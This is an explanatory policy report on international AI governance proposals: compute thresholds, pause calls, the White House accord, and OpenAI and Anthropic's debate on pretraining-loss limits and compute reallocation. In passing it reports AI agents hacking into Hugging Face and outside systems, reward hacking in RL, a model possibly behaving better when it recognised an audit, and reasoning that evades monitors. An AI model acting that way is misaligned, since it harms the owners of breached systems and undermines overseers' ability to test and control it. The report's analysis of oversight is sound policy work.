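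That line is very high. At the price in MIRI's draft treaty, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $10 billion would buy 320,000 chips. Running at half speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 12 times California's threshold and 120 times the EU's. The real figure would be somewhat lower because part of the money would go on networking, power and buildings. A fixed price also becomes a weaker limit as chips improve, since $10 billion buys more computation each year. By contrast, Altman told Senator Ossoff in 2023 that he expected a compute threshold to fall.

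Two months later, in the *Washington Post*, he described the IAEA as one possible model and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, as another. He also suggested linking the national AI safety institutes and rewarding countries that accepted democratic rules for AI with money to expand their computing capacity.

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI, the *Washington Post* reported. This can be reconciled with his 2023 licensing plan, which he had meant for later systems, but he was now asking for less regulation even though OpenAI's models had become much more capable.

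In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again proposed an international body like the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 8 June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a new purpose for such a body in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that it should enable the world to take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety and alignment could keep pace. Four days earlier, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* treated the two statements as a common appeal.

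The only trigger Altman and Pachocki gave was "when needed." They did not say who would decide, or whether the decision would depend on compute, capability or something else. In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment work needs this help, but automated research is also why they expected that a slowdown might be necessary.

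Altman added an incentive in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He thought the forum could also restrain the commercial pressure to race. The threat of losing access would matter to a country without its own frontier developer, but much less to China. SiliconANGLE saw enforcement as the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

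OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later that month. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, and told reporters in Washington that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that OpenAI could not "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on monitoring its models. Asked why he did not meet Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to agree on a plan, he said, "I think that will happen." He also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News'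 *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that those models would stay under human control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that he asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards for testing capabilities and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.

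Taken literally, a standard of zero risk would forbid all frontier training, so a regulator could use only the "strong case" requirement. If someone other than the company judges the case, this requirement is stricter than the approval before release that Altman had rejected 16 months earlier, because it is a condition on training. He did not propose a compute threshold or a cap.

Altman also told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and promised that OpenAI would do so again. The July pause supports his claim. But the *New York Times* reported six days later that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

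### Elon Musk and the 2023 pause letter

Musk was the only one of these four leaders to sign the March 2023 open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to a six-month halt on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". They quoted Altman's sentence about limiting the growth of compute and said the time to do so had come.

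This would have worked as a ceiling for six months, which is more than Altman, Hassabis or Amodei asked for that year. But the ceiling had no number, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute (the research group Epoch AI later estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP), and "powerful" could mean either size or ability. The signatories treated compute separately, asking for regulatory "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing capacity.

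Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that month, and it released its first model by the end of the year. He later said he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause. His rivals could reasonably suspect that a halt at GPT-4's level would have helped him catch up, although many signatories, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had no such interest.

At the British summit in November 2023, Musk called for a "third-party referee" that could observe the leading companies and raise concerns. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required safety plans and a means of shutting a model down, but would not have limited a model's size. The governor vetoed it. Of all the leaders covered here, Musk gave the clearest support to a rule with a compute threshold, though the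 rule was for one state rather than international.

Musk stayed out of the industry's calls for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, so his endorsement of Amodei was a surprise. It is unclear from his statement, "Dario is right," which of Amodei's three steps he accepts.

### Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese labs

In May 2023, three days after OpenAI published its post, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them. This would have let regulators oversee the hardware without limiting how much of it a company could use. That October, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division but was then at another company, called for an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might "run away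 from us". This is a conditional pause with no test for when it would apply, much like the one Altman described to the Senate.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called regulation of AI research counterproductive and in October 2023 accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 for releasing model weights openly, partly because he doubted that closed development would keep the technology from China. Open release makes an international threshold harder to enforce, since developers can modify downloaded models beyond the reach of inspectors.

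Both companies nevertheless signed a conditional promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as did 14 others, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They undertook not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary's wording of the condition, "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The promise covered both American and Chinese companies, but each company chose its own risk thresholds and no outside body could enforce them.

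Zhipu's signature is some evidence that a Chinese lab can accept the principle of stopping. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments, which were also voluntary. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken about compute limits mainly as something the United States imposes on his company. He said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. Berkowitz, an American reporter, wrote in September 2026 that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". This is his judgement, but none of the replies to Amodei that he described came from the head of a leading Chinese lab.

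### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees called for international coordination before most of their chief executives did. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 staff of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

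The letter's signatories requested the tools to slow AI development, not a slowdown itself, so the headline of CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) overstated their request. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed this difference and thought it explained why so many people signed. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". The letter accommodates both views because it does not specify what the tools would measure or when anyone should use them. They could include compute limits, among many other things.

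Support varied by lab. Mowshowitz reproduced a first-day count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the staff listed on LinkedIn. Senior people were much better represented than staff overall. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, was among the 1,324 names that Willison later reported. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing.

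Anthropic endorsed the letter outright. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and the company said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected that readers could take phrases such as "emerging risks" to mean ordinary security problems, when many signatories had human extinction in mind.

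### The White House accord

The pact Altman hinted at did not appear in September, unless he meant the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump signed the accord on 29 September, 17 days after the replies to Amodei. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it with him.

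The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted at length:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
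3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports.

None of the four limits how much compute a company may use or how fast its models may improve. The duties apply to "frontier models" but set no compute threshold for what counts as one. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the company must fix the problem but need not stop training. Nvidia, whose chips are used for much of the world's AI training, took on no duty to track those chips.

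The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). For now the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the signatories already followed several of its recommendations.

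The third layer resembles the first of Amodei's September steps, though an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord omits his other two steps, limits on the rate of progress and coordination with authoritarian governments, and no foreign company or government signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". On the day of Amodei's essay, David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He now said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

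## Do the labs still think training compute is the right thing to limit?

The White House accord committed the companies to meeting about safety standards but did not settle what those standards would measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well models predict text, and Altman presented the idea as a way to further the accord's goals. Anthropic replied on 4 December that it had doubts about Pachocki's measure. It also disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold.

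### Pachocki's limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, before the later stages that turn it into an assistant. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss averages these probabilities on a logarithmic scale, and perplexity expresses the same result differently:

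loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent to choosing each token from 2.7 equally likely options. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

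Pachocki proposes that labs adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review* in December. This conditional pause goes further than the licences OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023, because it acts as a ceiling until a lab reaches the milestone.

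A limit on loss, unlike a limit on FLOP, applies to the result of pretraining. If two developers each spend 10^26 FLOP but one has better data and algorithms, a compute cap treats them alike, while a loss limit may stop only the one with the better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a METR employee who considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from more efficient use of compute.

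But loss is harder to verify than compute, because checking it requires access to the model and to a test text that the developer has not trained on. The companies' loss figures also cannot be compared yet, because each company tests its models on its own code. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but Fable does not necessarily predict better. Mowshowitz thought the trend in each company's figures would still be useful. A common limit would need either a shared test or a separate number for each lab.

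*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki's essay puts the next window for new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI had an internal model at 0.732 in November. From there, reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer rate or a year and a half at the older one, and reaching 0.68 would take about four months or well over two years. A limit in that range would therefore matter soon if the acceleration is real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the change.

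Even an accurate curve would not show where to put the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI noticed the link between a loss of 0.76 and open mathematical problems afterwards. A dangerous ability could appear before the next limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 explains the advantages of loss in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, and it saturates less easily than a benchmark on which models reach full marks. It may also give warning of abilities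 that nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before the next stage of training begins.

That next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to problems. Kaplan objected mainly that pretraining loss cannot measure improvements from RL. He compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

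| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores are only roughly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. But the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 and the gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet are each between models from the same company.

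Kaplan also warned that developers could distort pretraining loss once it became a limit. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train towards a different mathematical objective, making loss look worse without weakening the model that emerges from RL. This would barely affect sales, since customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. To lower a general capability score, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, which auditors could catch more easily.

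His remaining objection was that limiting only pretraining would push labs into heavier RL on smaller models, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developer did not intend. Kaplan offered some evidence that stronger pretraining helps with alignment. Four recent Claude models went through the same training after pretraining, and the larger ones did better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better.

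This is thin evidence for a policy. Kaplan called it preliminary and noted that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Pachocki is concerned that stronger pretraining could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or another model to check. Kaplan answered that the monitoring models can improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

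These objections are strongest against a limit based on pretraining loss alone. Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements", and a second limit on capability after RL would have caught o3, so the two companies' positions are closer than they seem in the exchange. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three kinds of evidence: general capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does itself. Evaluators embedded in the labs would check the results, and, as Amodei had proposed, the labs would wait before using a new internal model to help with further research.

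Access to internal models matters because rules that apply at release would miss them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the AECI, compared with 179.4 for its strongest released model, Fable 5.2. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay mentions no outside checks, so each lab could be left to judge whether it had met its own milestone.

### Most Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP

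Kaplan also disclosed in his article that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He argued that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run and without limiting the speed of its research. If he is right, a worldwide cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would not slow such a developer.

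The figure also matters for existing law, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. A single run above that threshold brings a developer under SB 53, but the developer must publish a report at release only for models that exceed it. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He defended the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic had proposed in June and said it might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believed it trained models more efficiently. That makes it harder to dismiss the disclosure as an attempt to escape regulation.

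Sacks had criticized the lower threshold four days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his objection that it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers. Anthropic's disclosure shows that the 10^27 figure is at least ten times too high for most recent Claude models. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's proposal only partly address his separate concern about costs.

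### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls as follows:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 6^t

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute required would fall below MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. MIRI's team assumed a threefold yearly gain, and at that rate it would take about four years.

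Governments can lower the threshold, as Altman expected in 2023 that they would have to. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP makes up for only about 15 months of progress. To keep covering the same level of ability, a government would have to divide the threshold by six every year. If it started at 10^26, the threshold would cover models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP) after two years, and many more developers would have to comply. That may be acceptable for a duty to report training runs, but it is much harder to justify for a ban, which would also forbid a great deal of harmless work.

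### Can compute still verify an international agreement?

The day after Kaplan's article appeared, the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If strong models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, a smaller, better hidden cluster might be enough. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long.

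The arithmetic supports the worry over a period of years. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half speed would need more than six years to perform 10^26 operations. If training methods became six times more efficient each year, then after two years the same result would take only 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which the cluster could perform in about nine weeks. This assumes that the secret project has the latest methods, which it would if everyone had to publish them.

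The forum member Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models did not mean all of them, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could cut this to a third, so a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. He estimated that the pretraining run Anthropic had postponed would take around 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are consistent with what Anthropic disclosed. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost eight months to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster of that size is difficult to hide.

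The disclosure therefore weakens the case for a permanent cap on individual runs more than the case for monitoring large clusters. For some time, inspectors could still find the facilities that train the strongest models, but a treaty based on a fixed compute threshold would need regular revision.

### Limiting how companies allocate their compute

Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL as well as the final training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP with the chips at half their peak speed would cost about $110 million, or roughly 1% of that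 quarter's spending. A limit on single training runs would leave out nearly everything else the company does with its chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued for restricting this wider category. METR had attributed 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli reduced that share to less than half by allowing for the extra compute that the company would have had reason to give its more productive researchers. He used a model in which software progress is proportional to:

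(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In this model, halving R&D compute slows progress by about 27% if labour stays the same. The loss would be larger where AI does the research, since AI labour also runs on chips. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli wrote that his main result did not depend on this exact equation.

Anthropic has published some of the information that such a limit would need. In September it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Nobody could verify a promise from one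 week of the company's own figures, but Anthropic planned to let embedded evaluators monitor such measures. It also expected the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed turning this kind of disclosure into a limit. Its paper *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would have companies log every job on their chips, convert the hours into a common unit and classify each job by whether it improves AI capabilities. An independent auditor would check the published totals. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%.

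Disclosure could also help enforce other limits. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing even a delay before a model helps with research requires knowing what a company's chips are doing, since the company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. Pachocki's loss limit has the same weakness, because a lab could pretrain a better model and never report it.

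The difficult part is deciding which projects count as capabilities work. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, may improve both its safety and its usefulness. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a wrongly exempted project does more damage to a slowdown than a wrongly restricted one. Dean and Larsen acknowledged in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the longer version of the reallocation proposal, that companies might mislabel projects or use outside computers, but they thought stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

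Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway AI progress, by a year. In Tadepalli's model, cutting the share from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress at first. But a cap set as a share of compute loosens as a company's compute grows. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold in a year, in line with its spending, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as capabilities research used before the cap. Larsen and Dean thought a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the time to reach a more durable agreement.
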